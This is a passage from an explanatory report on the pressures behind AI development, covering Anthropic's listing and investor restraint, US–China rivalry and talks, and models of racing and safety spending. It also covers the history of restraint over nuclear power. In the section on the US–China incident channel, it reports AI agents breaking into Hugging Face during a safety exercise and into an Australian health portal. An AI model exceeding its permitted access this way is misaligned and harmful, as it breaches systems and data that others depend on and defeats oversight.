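Anthropic's shareholders also have less power than those of most companies. A single share held by the founders' company carries 50.1 percent of the vote on ordinary matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can choose a majority of the directors. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, promised to take as long as necessary over safety and said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." The share structure makes the promise more credible, but the company still has to cover its costs. thezvi interprets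 the filing to mean that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators but won't slow down further unless the rest of the industry does.

### How outside money can restrain developers

A company that depends on outside money is also affected by its investors' concerns, such as interest rates. Rates matter because most of the profits investors hope for are years away. At an interest rate of 8 percent, $100 billion of profit in ten years is worth $46 billion today. At 10 percent, it is worth $39 billion. Even with no change in the technology, a rise of two percentage points would cut the value of that profit by about a sixth.

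Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from usage-based fees, so it falls as soon as customers cut their budgets and use Claude less. Its five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express. An unknown part of its sales comes from other developers that use Claude's outputs to train their own models, a practice called distillation. Anthropic is trying to limit this, so it may have to give up some revenue to protect its lead.

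22V Research (2026), an investment research firm, found that its clients worried a large cyberattack by an AI model would lead the government to regulate or stop AI development. Anthropic lists special taxes on AI and copyright disputes over training data among its risks, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. If investors demanded a higher return because of such risks, a law could slow spending before any regulator enforced it.

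There are signs that investors can impose some discipline. In April, Axios cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's heavy spending on compute had reduced demand for its shares. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, reported that by November AI stocks had lost ground amid worries about capital spending, weaker demand and the wait for returns. But investors were reacting to spending they thought would be unprofitable, not to danger, so they might not object to a reckless project with a good chance of profit.

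The restraint also affects some developers more than others. Google and Meta can fund much of their AI work from other businesses, although capital spending now takes up most of the operating profits of the largest cloud companies, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic has almost $250 billion in hand and could also get through a poor year in the markets. A smaller developer could not, so tighter credit might leave fewer companies developing frontier AI without slowing the leaders much.

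### Why a company puts research before paying customers

According to Gan's reading of the filing, paying customers accounted for at most 38 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. These are upper limits because the cost of serving customers can include things other than compute. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access took up at most another 7 percent in the first half of 2026, which leaves at least 66 percent for training, research and the company's own use of Claude.

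Anthropic made this choice while customers wanted more than it could supply. On average, each dollar it spent on serving them brought in nearly seven dollars of revenue. An extra dollar would probably have brought in less, since the customers left waiting may be those who pay least. Even so, the company evidently expects research to be very valuable.

Serving customers has become much cheaper for Anthropic. Its revenue grew fourteenfold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while the cost of serving customers only a little more than doubled. Cheaper serving would lower the share of spending that goes to serving customers even if nobody waited longer for an answer, so the falling share does not prove that Anthropic rations its customers more strictly than before.

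Competition is one reason to favour research, since a model loses customers when a better one appears. Another is that AI increasingly helps to build AI. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to its code in September 2026. In thezvi's reading, the company's core plan is for each model to do much of the work of making its successor, and Anthropic warns in the filing that it will lose to its rivals if this plan fails.

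Gan's model shows why the loop would make research so attractive. The pace of progress in it is

*pace = φ(F) × (xK)^ε*

where *K* is the company's total compute and *x* is the share that goes to capability research. The exponent *ε* determines how much extra compute helps, and *φ(F)* is how productive a model of capability *F* is as a researcher. Gan sets *ε* at one half. Raising the research share from 50 to 66 percent then speeds up progress by only 15 percent, which looks like a poor return on a third more compute. But *φ* grows as the models improve, and in Gan's scenario research with the same compute is ten times as fast at the end as at the start. A company that moves ahead early therefore has a better researcher in every month that follows, while a company that serves more customers today gets only today's revenue.

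These values come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from measurements of any company. If *φ* rose only slightly, the case for keeping customers waiting would be much weaker. The share of code that Claude writes can't show how much *φ* rises, for the same reason that a surge in coding produced few extra releases. Once AI does most of the programming, researchers spend more time waiting for experiments to run. More compute could speed up those experiments, so a developer whose models write most of its code has even more reason to take chips from its customers.

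## How far does rivalry between the United States and China drive AI development?

Commercial competition would push American developers to build better models even if China had no AI industry. Rivalry between the two countries adds to that pressure mainly through their governments, which decide what to regulate, what to buy and what companies may sell abroad.

### What the US government wants

In January 2025, President Trump rescinded President Biden's order requiring AI companies to report basic safety information. Six months later the White House published its AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race", which promised to cut red tape and made "dominance in this global race" its primary goal. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, quote the plan's reasoning that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits.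 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has ordered the armed forces to build AI into various military systems. He argues that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

Trump held to this position when calls for regulation grew in September 2026. Before meeting Chinese President Xi Jinping at the White House on 24 September, he said of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and claimed that China agreed (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). His reason was to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

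### What the Chinese government wants

China's State Council, its cabinet, declared in a 2017 plan that the country should become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mostly about the use of AI. It sets adoption targets for AI agents and smart devices of more than 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030.

In the Brookings Institution podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings describes China's official attitude as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". Chinese officials, he means, want AI in factories, schools, hospitals, drug discovery and government offices, whereas American developers are fixed on reaching artificial general intelligence. R. David Edelman, who worked on technology policy in the Obama White House, compares this to China's approach to 5G mobile networks, where it gained ground through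 technical standards and manufacturing. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba also publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Edelman says some American firms privately admit using these models despite misgivings, because they cost about 5 percent as much as American ones.

China can focus on using AI and still want to win. Edelman thinks the idea of a race is more deeply embedded in Chinese policy than in American policy, where politicians often use it to justify what they have already decided. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another American think tank, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the Chinese military wants AI so it can decide and act faster than its adversaries.

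When Americans called for tighter rules in September, Beijing answered with proposals for cooperation. Xi urged safeguards at the White House, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). He also said the two countries should "jointly prevent abuse and misuse" and stop putting up barriers against each other (Sputnik's *China, US Can Continue Dialogue on AI to Weigh Risks, Benefits* (2026)). The barriers are presumably American limits on chip sales. A foreign ministry spokesman said the United Nations should have a central role in governing AI (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). These statements contain no offer to slow Chinese development if the United States slows its own.

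Both governments are also recruiting other countries. In July 2026, China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which now has 37 members, mostly poorer countries. The United States leads Pax Silica, a group of 26 that wants to depend less on China for chips and minerals. *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*, an editorial in Hong Kong's The Standard, compares the two groups to NATO and the Warsaw Pact but concedes the likeness is limited. Pax Silica's declaration is not binding, and Kazakhstan belongs to both groups.

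### Money, permission and justification

Rivalry could speed up development by bringing in public money, but in the United States that money is small compared with private investment. In the summer of 2025, the Defense Department signed AI contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Together they come to about 0.1 percent of the $725 billion that four cloud companies planned to spend in 2026, so even a tenfold increase would barely change the total. Chan attributes the private spending to a race among American developers to reach AGI first. The Chinese state plans more of its country's AI development, and export controls have given it another reason to fund a domestic chip industry. Rivalry between the two countries therefore probably explains a larger share of investment in China than in the United States.

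The rivalry also makes governments reluctant to regulate AI, because they fear falling behind. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation after supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose to China. The ban never became law. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to "saddle AI developers with European style regulations".

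It is hard to say how many AI rules the United States would have without its rivalry with China. The Action Plan also told officials to remove references to climate change, misinformation and diversity from federal safety guidance, a change that has little to do with that rivalry. An administration with those priorities might have cut AI rules anyway. Rivalry also creates rules, mainly export controls. Another example is the penalties Trump announced in November for companies that try to build data centres outside the United States (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)).

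Companies cite China to justify lighter regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects examples from the comments that developers sent to the White House while it was drafting the Action Plan. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google wrote that in a global competition "policy decisions will determine the outcome". Such arguments affect development only if politicians act on them, but they appeal to both parties. Chuck Schumer, who leads the Democrats in the Senate, has said that if America falls behind China on AI, it will fall behind everywhere.

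The industry's behaviour is less consistent. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, wanted to sell chips to China, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, agrees. Trump says he would allow sales of older chips only, arguing that China will make its own if it can't buy them. Such sales may make commercial sense, but a government that thought a few months' lead would decide the century would be unlikely to let its rival buy the means to catch up. The race therefore seems to count for more in arguments about safety rules than in those about exports.

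### Does a lead matter?

The case for racing begins with weapons and computer security. Even a temporary lead would be valuable, because a country with better AI might find flaws in its rival's software first, and could then repair its own systems or break into the other side's. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues that American developers need to stay ahead to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI, and American officials point to reports that attackers have already used Chinese AI tools (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

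Law professors Arbel and Tokson reply that the comparison with a race is wrong. The space race ended when astronauts reached the Moon, but AI has no such finish line. A country could win permanently only by using a temporary advantage to conquer the other, destroy its ability to do AI research or threaten it into submission. Arbel and Tokson argue that if American politicians mean that, they should say so. The two professors also doubt that even very advanced AI could disable China's nuclear weapons, many of which are not connected to any network.

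Arbel and Tokson's other main argument is that knowledge spreads to rivals. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that spends longer reasoning before it answers. The company revealed little about its methods, but the release showed that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. A leader that moves faster may therefore speed up its rivals too. A commercial lead may not last either, because customers can switch to a cheaper or better model. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge exceptions such as stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines, where leads have lasted for decades. They attribute those leads to factories and practical manufacturing skill, which are harder to copy than software.

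These points show that nobody can win permanently, but a country can still benefit from being ahead, as the United States has with stealth aircraft. Arbel and Tokson agree that an American lead is worth having, but object to treating it as a reason to skip the cost-benefit analysis that governments apply to drugs or cars.

AI that improves itself could speed up progress, and the faster progress is, the larger the gap in ability that a six-month lead creates. Suppose two countries follow the same path, with one six months ahead, and measure their AI by how many software flaws it can find in a day. If that number doubles once a year, the leader finds 1.4 times as many flaws as the follower. If it doubles every two months, the leader finds 8 times as many, and if it doubles every month, 64 times as many.

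Arbel and Tokson expect the follower to catch up soon after its own systems begin to improve themselves, but that would happen only if the leader had slowed down by then. They give good reasons to think it would, since technologies usually yield diminishing returns and AI would run short of hardware and electricity, which China is adding faster than the United States. But nobody knows whether those limits would slow the leader before the gap became large enough to matter in a war, and much of the disagreement about the race is over that question.

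Fear can also turn a perceived race into a real one. If each government treats the other's investment as a threat and responds by investing more, both end up less safe, which international relations scholars call the security dilemma. Arbel and Tokson warn that talk of a race may create one. This is a reason for both governments to change their behavior, but it gives neither much reason to change alone once the other has started racing.

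### Does deregulation leave both countries less secure?

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, accepts national security as the goal and asks whether dropping safety rules serves it. He uses "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that each extra month of speed is worth more to a country's security than any reduction in risk from oversight. He argues that this belief assumes that a lead lasts, that rules seriously slow developers down, and that going faster without safeguards makes the country safer on balance.

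Suppose the United States and China each require tests that delay a new model by three months, and the United States drops its requirement to get ahead. If China responds by dropping its own, both countries get their models three months sooner without testing them. Neither has gained on the other, and an accident has become more likely in both countries.

Abiri divides the added danger into three periods, taken from Dario Amodei's 2023 testimony to the US Senate. The early threats are cyberattacks and disinformation that AI produces on a huge scale. Later, models could guide small groups through making a biological weapon, unless governments screen orders for synthetic DNA and test what the models can do. In the long run, competing countries might deploy AI that no one can control. Such an accident or attack would also harm the country that was ahead.

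Abiri's evidence is uneven. To show that leads don't last, he reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months. But these figures come from users' votes on Chatbot Arena and end in early 2025. Users can rate two models almost equally as conversation partners even if one is much better at hacking. Edelman reports that estimates of the current American lead range from 3 to 18 months.

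Much of the research Abiri cites on whether rules slow developers down concerns pollution. A review by the economists Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato found that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can encourage cleaner technology. This shows that regulation need not ruin an industry. Still, a safety rule strong enough to keep a dangerous AI model off the market must sometimes delay its developer. A car maker that spends an extra year on a cleaner engine rarely loses its market, but the argument for racing is that delay might matter more in AI.

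Fast copying also causes a problem for Abiri's side. If Chinese developers can match an American model within months and publish the result for anyone to download, an American rule that keeps a dangerous ability out of American models will protect people only for those months. This weakens the case for one country regulating models on its own, but some safeguards would still help. A company that checks DNA orders for dangerous sequences can refuse to make them regardless of which country's model designed them. A few months' warning can also be enough to fix software flaws before attackers have the tools to exploit them.

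Even if the defenders of racing are right that a short lead could be decisive, it would help the leader only if it could control its own system. Arbel and Tokson argue that nobody yet knows how to control AI far more capable than people. A government that skipped safety work might build such a system first and gain nothing. A lead could also allow time for caution, since a developer six months ahead can spend three months on testing and still be first.

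The strength of the argument for racing therefore depends on the rule. It has some force against a requirement that might delay a model by six months while China continued, but almost none against a requirement to report accidents or test results, since reporting takes staff time and need not delay anything. Yet the Biden order that Trump rescinded in the name of innovation imposed mainly reporting duties on developers.

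### The US–China dialogue on AI

The two governments began formal talks on AI while their leaders were still competing in public. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue, which first met during trade talks in New York and Washington between 20 and 23 September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. After the White House summit that week, both sides announced that they would "exchange views on risks and benefits" and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two announcements, quoted in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The two sides scheduled another exchange for November.

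On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to share their methods for testing advanced models before release. He had earlier suggested that they might discuss uncontrollable AI agents and how to keep cyber and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. In its account of the meeting, China promised greater cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*).

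The next day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA found no such agreement in the written statements, and neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would check it. Requiring an officer to approve every strike would restrict an army far more than requiring an officer to switch the system on. Also on 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails". This was a clear change from September, but he gave no details. That week, he had told other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

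It is unclear whether Bessent and He held the exchange due in November as a separate session. The known results of that month's diplomacy are an unwritten understanding about military AI and a promise of guardrails. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the September summit's limited results might already be near the most the relationship allows, because China is close enough behind the United States in AI to believe it can catch up (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*).

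The incident channel could be useful even without an agreement to slow down. Earlier in 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during what was meant to be a safety exercise. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If an American agent broke into a Chinese hospital's systems, Beijing might mistake an accident for an attack, and a quick message from Washington could prevent retaliation.

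The American government would have to know about the accident before it could send that message. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need to make large AI companies report serious incidents at home, and then agree on which ones to share. California already requires incident reports, but the channel would need a national system. Triolo also thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. A useful warning would have to explain how the agent got into the hospital's computers, and the other government would learn from it what American agents can do.

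## When does competition make developers spend less on safety?

Competition can raise or lower safety spending. A developer may lose customers to a faster rival if it spends two more months testing a model, but it may also lose them if its model keeps giving wrong answers. Researchers have modelled both situations, and their results depend mainly on who suffers when an AI model fails and whether developers can see and respond to what their rivals do.

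### A race that the fastest team wins

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its speed is *c* − *s*, and the fastest team wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works as intended. If the winner chose *s* = 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30 percent, however careful the other teams were.

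A team scores 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival builds a safe AI. Here *e* is enmity, or how bad the team thinks it is to lose to a rival. A team with zero enmity doesn't mind who builds the safe AI, while a team with full enmity (*e* = 1) thinks a rival's safe AI is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams with full enmity know each other's capabilities, which are 0.9 and 0.7. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, its speed would be 0.4, and the follower could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3. The follower would do so because it prefers an almost 30 percent chance of building a safe AI to losing, which is worth nothing to it. The leader can be sure of winning only if the follower would lose even without any precautions, so it lowers its safety to 0.2, the size of its lead, and wins with an 80 percent chance of disaster. If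 the follower's capability were 0.1, the lead would be 0.8, and the leader could choose a safety level of 0.8 and still be sure of winning.

With less enmity, the leader can be more careful. Its safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5 allow a safety level of 0.4. To win, the follower would have to cut its own safety to 0.2, which would give it an expected score of 0.2. If it loses, its expected score is also 0.2, because there is a 40 percent chance that the leader's AI will be safe, an outcome the follower values at 0.5, so it has no reason to speed up.

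### More rivals and more information

The table shows the chance of disaster for teams whose capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1, calculated with the formulas in Armstrong and colleagues.

| What teams know | Two teams, full enmity | Five teams, full enmity | Two teams, half enmity | Five teams, half enmity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
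| Only their own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams make the race more dangerous here because they make it closer. When teams know their own and each other's capabilities, the average lead falls from one third with two teams to one sixth with five.

Knowing about capabilities can make a race more dangerous. Two teams with full enmity that know neither their own capability nor their rival's both choose a safety level of 0.5. If they know both capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead. A lead of more than 0.5 makes the leader more careful than it would be without that knowledge, but three quarters of races are closer than that, so the knowledge raises the danger on average. A different danger arises when each team knows only its own capability. A weak team then has little chance of winning unless it takes large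 risks, and sometimes all the teams are weak and have reason to take such risks.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity between teams through joint projects, shared discoveries or mergers. They would also favour technical approaches in which cutting corners on safety saves little time. In their model, if capabilities range from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, skill matters more relative to risk-taking, and the chance of disaster falls from 67 to 42 percent for two fully hostile teams that know each other's capabilities. Publishing how close the teams are could make disaster more likely, although they accept that secrecy also makes it harder to build trust.

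These percentages come from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. In the model, the race has a single finish line and each team chooses its safety level once, and both assumptions matter a great deal. Arbel and Tokson deny that real AI development has a single finish line. If a developer could lose this month's race and still sell a better model next year, it would have less reason to take risks with safety.

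### Dividing a budget between speed and safety

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) studied how compute prices and safety subsidies affect racing developers that split the compute they buy between safety and performance. A tax on all chips raises the cost of safety and performance work equally, so a developer that fears falling behind may spend less on safety. A subsidy for safety compute makes safety cheaper relative to performance, but it can still fail to increase safety work. If a developer already uses 20,000 chips for safety and the government pays for 10,000 of them, the developer can spend the savings on performance and leave its safety work unchanged. A subsidy limited to additional safety chips would avoid this, provided that an inspector could tell what the chips were being used for.

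In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms also divide their resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

When enough firms compete, they all keep racing even though AGI has a negative expected value for whoever builds it. For example, suppose the winner gains 100 if its AGI is safe, every firm loses 300 in a disaster, and the chance of disaster is 40 percent. The winner's expected value is 60 − 120 = −60. But a firm that drops out still has an expected loss of 120 from a rival's AGI. If staying in gives it a one-in-five chance of winning and doesn't change the risk much, its expected result improves by 12 (one-fifth of 60), so it stays. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where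 Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda work, suggests that this could explain why some AI executives warn of catastrophe while investing billions. It could also explain why they ask for regulation, since a rule that binds every firm relieves each of them of the pressure to keep up.

In this model, a cap on each developer's compute would delay AGI, but if there are few developers, it could also make AGI more dangerous when it came. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner. When there are few developers, extra resources also make AGI safer because the developers spend some of them on safety, but when there are many, they make it more dangerous. We can't tell which case applies today just by counting developers, because the cutoff between few and many presumably also depends on how much they expect to gain from winning and lose in a disaster.

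Dziuda would limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, so that they can afford both safety and new capabilities. In the model, if one firm can convincingly commit to going slower and spending more on safety, its rivals slow down as well. A government project that puts safety before speed also makes private firms more cautious.

Competition can either speed up or delay AI deployment. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that the advantage of being first can make firms deploy AI too early, especially when their technologies are similar. But a firm may also wait to learn from a rival's experience, and then too few firms enter the market. "Too early" and "too few" are relative to what would maximise the firms' joint profit, so the results don't show which timing would be best for the public.

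### When rivals can watch each other

Real developers can change their plans when a rival speeds up or slows down. In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study when two firms that care only about profit would pace themselves without government intervention. Critics say such intervention could mostly protect the incumbents.

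In their model, safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and each firm can develop at any speed up to a maximum. There is no danger until the more capable firm goes beyond what safety knowledge can handle. After that, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

An example with invented numbers shows how the firms decide. Suppose that developing at full speed raises a firm's own profit by 40 percent a year and cuts its rival's by 30 percent a year, and that safety advances at half of full speed. If both firms race, their profits grow by 10 percent a year. If both slow down to match the pace of safety, their profits grow by 5 percent a year. For simplicity, the risk of disaster is the same however far the leading firm is ahead of safety.

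If that risk is below 5 percent a year, the firms race, because the extra growth is worth more to them than avoiding the danger. Between 5 and 20 percent, both would be better off pacing, but each does what it expects its rival to do, so they may race anyway. Above 20 percent, racing forever is no longer stable. A leader that slowed to half speed would lose 20 of the 40 points of growth that full speed brings, but avoiding the danger for a while would be worth more to it, even if its rival kept racing.

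Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms that limit their pace to that of safety research give up less growth. If safety research advanced at 80 percent of full speed, the two thresholds would fall from 5 and 20 percent to 2 and 8 percent. But if safety is already too far behind, the leader keeps racing instead of pacing, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long.

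A measure that made it less dangerous to run ahead of safety research, without speeding up that research, could increase the risk of disaster. If it cut the danger of running ahead from 6 to 4 percent a year, firms that had been keeping pace with safety research and facing no risk would start to race and face a 4 percent risk each year. A government promise to rescue developers after a disaster could also lead firms to race, because in this model only the loss of their own profits makes them careful. For the same reason, the prospect of a disaster that killed many people but left the developers in business would give them no reason to slow down.

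Secrecy also makes pacing harder. Developers' internal models are more capable than the ones they sell, so when one developer speeds up, its rivals may not notice for some time. By then, the faster developer has a lasting lead. With the numbers above, a 6 percent risk and future profits discounted at 15 percent a year, pacing can survive under the formula in Fudenberg and Koh only if firms keep new models hidden for less than about eight months. At a 10 percent risk, pacing could survive even if firms kept them hidden for more than three years. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the time before rivals find out.

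Information about rivals makes a race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where each team chooses once and can use the information only to work out how much risk it must take to win. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the information makes the race safer because a firm can respond when a rival speeds up, and the prospect of that response deters both from speeding up. An evaluator could perhaps provide this benefit without the danger by confirming that each developer is keeping to the agreed pace, but not revealing exactly how far ahead any of them is.

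Fudenberg and Koh's result concerns how fast firms develop AI. In their model, safety advances at the same rate regardless of how much firms spend on it, so the model can't show whether firms that limit their speed would also fund more safety research.

### When customers pay for the mistakes

Most failures of AI models are everyday errors rather than disasters. In Tsoy's model, these errors cost the provider's business customers money, and safety training benefits every customer at once, so a provider with more customers earns more from it. Suppose extra training costs the provider $2 million, saves each business $1 million, and lets the provider raise each customer's fees by half of that saving. With three customers, the provider would collect an extra $1.5 million in fees, so it would skip the training even though the customers would save $3 million. With five customers, it would collect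 an extra $2.5 million and do the training.

Competition among a provider's customers has a more mixed effect. A travel agency with a more reliable chatbot takes bookings from other agencies, so the agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. But fiercer competition also leaves them less profit to spend on it. Having more customers raises the provider's own safety spending. For a given number of customers, though, a provider that charges by use, as Anthropic mostly does, invests less in safety when their products are more alike and they compete more closely.

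Tsoy argues that, as long as switching providers is costly, competition among the providers themselves lowers fees but doesn't change how much they invest in safety. A provider doesn't have to be first, and it won't lose the whole market by spending another month on training.

In this model, larger fines for accidents raise safety investment but reduce profits. Moving part of the existing liability from the customers to the provider changes only the fees, because the provider passes the cost on. Adding new liability for the provider helps if training can prevent most accidents. If it can't, the new liability mainly makes AI less profitable, and both sides may then invest less in safety.

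These results differ from those of the race models because the harms differ. If a travel agency's chatbot has 10,000 conversations a month and gives wrong advice in one percent of them, a model that makes half as many mistakes prevents 50 a month, so the agency can notice the improvement it is paying for. But no agency could tell from experience whether a model has a 1 in 1,000 or a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of helping someone start an epidemic. Even if it could, it would have little reason to pay more for the safer model, since nearly all of the harm would fall on other people.

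Competition for business customers may lead a developer to spend more on preventing wrong answers while the race with other developers leads it to spend less on preventing catastrophes. Its total safety budget could then grow even as the risk of a catastrophe rises. Customers may pay for work that reduces both kinds of harm, such as training an agent not to exceed its permissions, but they have much less reason to pay for testing whether a model could help design a virus.

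### What could be measured

Each model predicts something that an outsider with access to developers' records could check.

| Model | What to compare | Result that would support the model |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Testing before release when a rival is close behind and when it is far behind | Developers with larger leads test more |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | The share of staff and compute that goes to safety before and after developers enter or merge | The share falls as the number of developers grows |
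| Fudenberg and Koh | Developers' pace before and after evaluators gain access to internal models | Developers slow down together once they can check on each other |
| Tsoy | Spending on everyday errors by providers with many and with few business customers | Providers with more customers spend more |

Surprise releases by rivals would provide better evidence of competition's effect than a simple comparison of leaders and followers, which could mislead because the leader's model may be more dangerous and need more tests. When a rival unexpectedly launches a strong model, a developer's lead shrinks while its own unreleased model stays the same. If the developer then launches earlier than planned and drops tests it had scheduled, competition is the likely reason. To check this, an evaluator would need the developer's testing plan from before the rival's launch, a list of the tests it completed,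 and separate figures for work on everyday errors and on rare disasters.

Laboratory experiments can better isolate the effect of competition, but their races are artificial. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links unsafe choices to a player's position in the race, the opponent's behaviour and what happened in the first round. These findings came from exploratory analyses rather than preregistered tests. The experiment also focused on risks to the players who took them, so it can't show how people behave when a disaster would hurt everyone.

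*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive to race into impatience for profits, disregard for the risk to others, and the wish to beat rivals, and estimates the size of each in a simulated period of rapid AI progress. Measuring these motives in real developers would show which policies are worth trying. Liability addresses disregard for the risk to others, and pacing agreements address the wish to beat rivals. A developer that was mainly impatient for profits would hurry even without rivals, so neither a merger nor an agreement would slow it much.

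## Have governments slowed or redirected earlier technologies?

Barnett and colleagues at Mechanize argue from the history of other technologies that nobody can choose the course of AI. They compare technology to a tree in which each invention grows out of earlier ones. Nobody could build a telescope, for example, before someone had learned to grind lenses. Once the earlier inventions exist, the next one tends to follow quickly, and two people often make it independently. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each found the same way to smelt aluminium. They see the same pattern in AI, where they estimate that the computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

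Some attempts at restraint failed. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored printing presses but could not stop the growth of Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. The United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s and gave up within five years.

Double inventions show that progress rarely depends on one person, but they are weak evidence of what a law can do, because nobody had forbidden Hall or Héroult to work on aluminium. The failed bans are better evidence, though Barnett and colleagues chose them to support an argument. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, argues in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people remember the weapons countries built and forget the ones they gave up. Few people have heard of the radiological "death dust" that the United States,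 Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned.

Maas has collected about 160 possible cases of delay or restraint, and says many need more study. Some look doubtful. For example, he attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to the masculine image of petrol cars, but petrol cars could also travel much further without stopping. Studying a few cases closely is therefore more useful than compiling a long list.

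### Civil nuclear power

Nuclear power is the best-documented case, because countries with similar economies treated it very differently. The research group AI Impacts compares four of them in *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023). After the 1973 oil crisis, the French government committed the country to nuclear power without a public or parliamentary debate, and nuclear plants came to supply about 70 percent of France's electricity. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and Italy had closed all four of its plants by 1990. A later Italian government put the cost of that decision at more than €50 billion and planned new reactors, but 94 percent of voters rejected them in 2011.

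Germany decided to close its nuclear plants after the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, and shut the last ones in April 2023. According to a study cited by AI Impacts, closing about half of them raised operating costs by $1.6 billion a year and caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution, while the reduction in nuclear waste and accident risk was worth $0.2 billion. The Japanese government has confirmed one death from radiation at Fukushima, so how strongly a country reacts to an accident evidently depends on much more than the number of people it kills.

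The United States never banned nuclear power, but its Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept tightening the safety rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Since 1978, American companies have started and finished only two reactors, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia.

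To estimate what the United States lost, AI Impacts considers a case in which new nuclear plants replace coal for a fifth of the country's electricity, about 800 terawatt-hours a year. It assumes that under different rules nuclear power could cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than coal, which would save $16 billion a year. Coal kills about 25 people per terawatt-hour, mostly through air pollution, so the switch would also prevent about 20,000 deaths a year. The cost assumption is generous, since it requires American companies to build reactors about as cheaply as South Korean companies do, at a quarter of the usual American cost.

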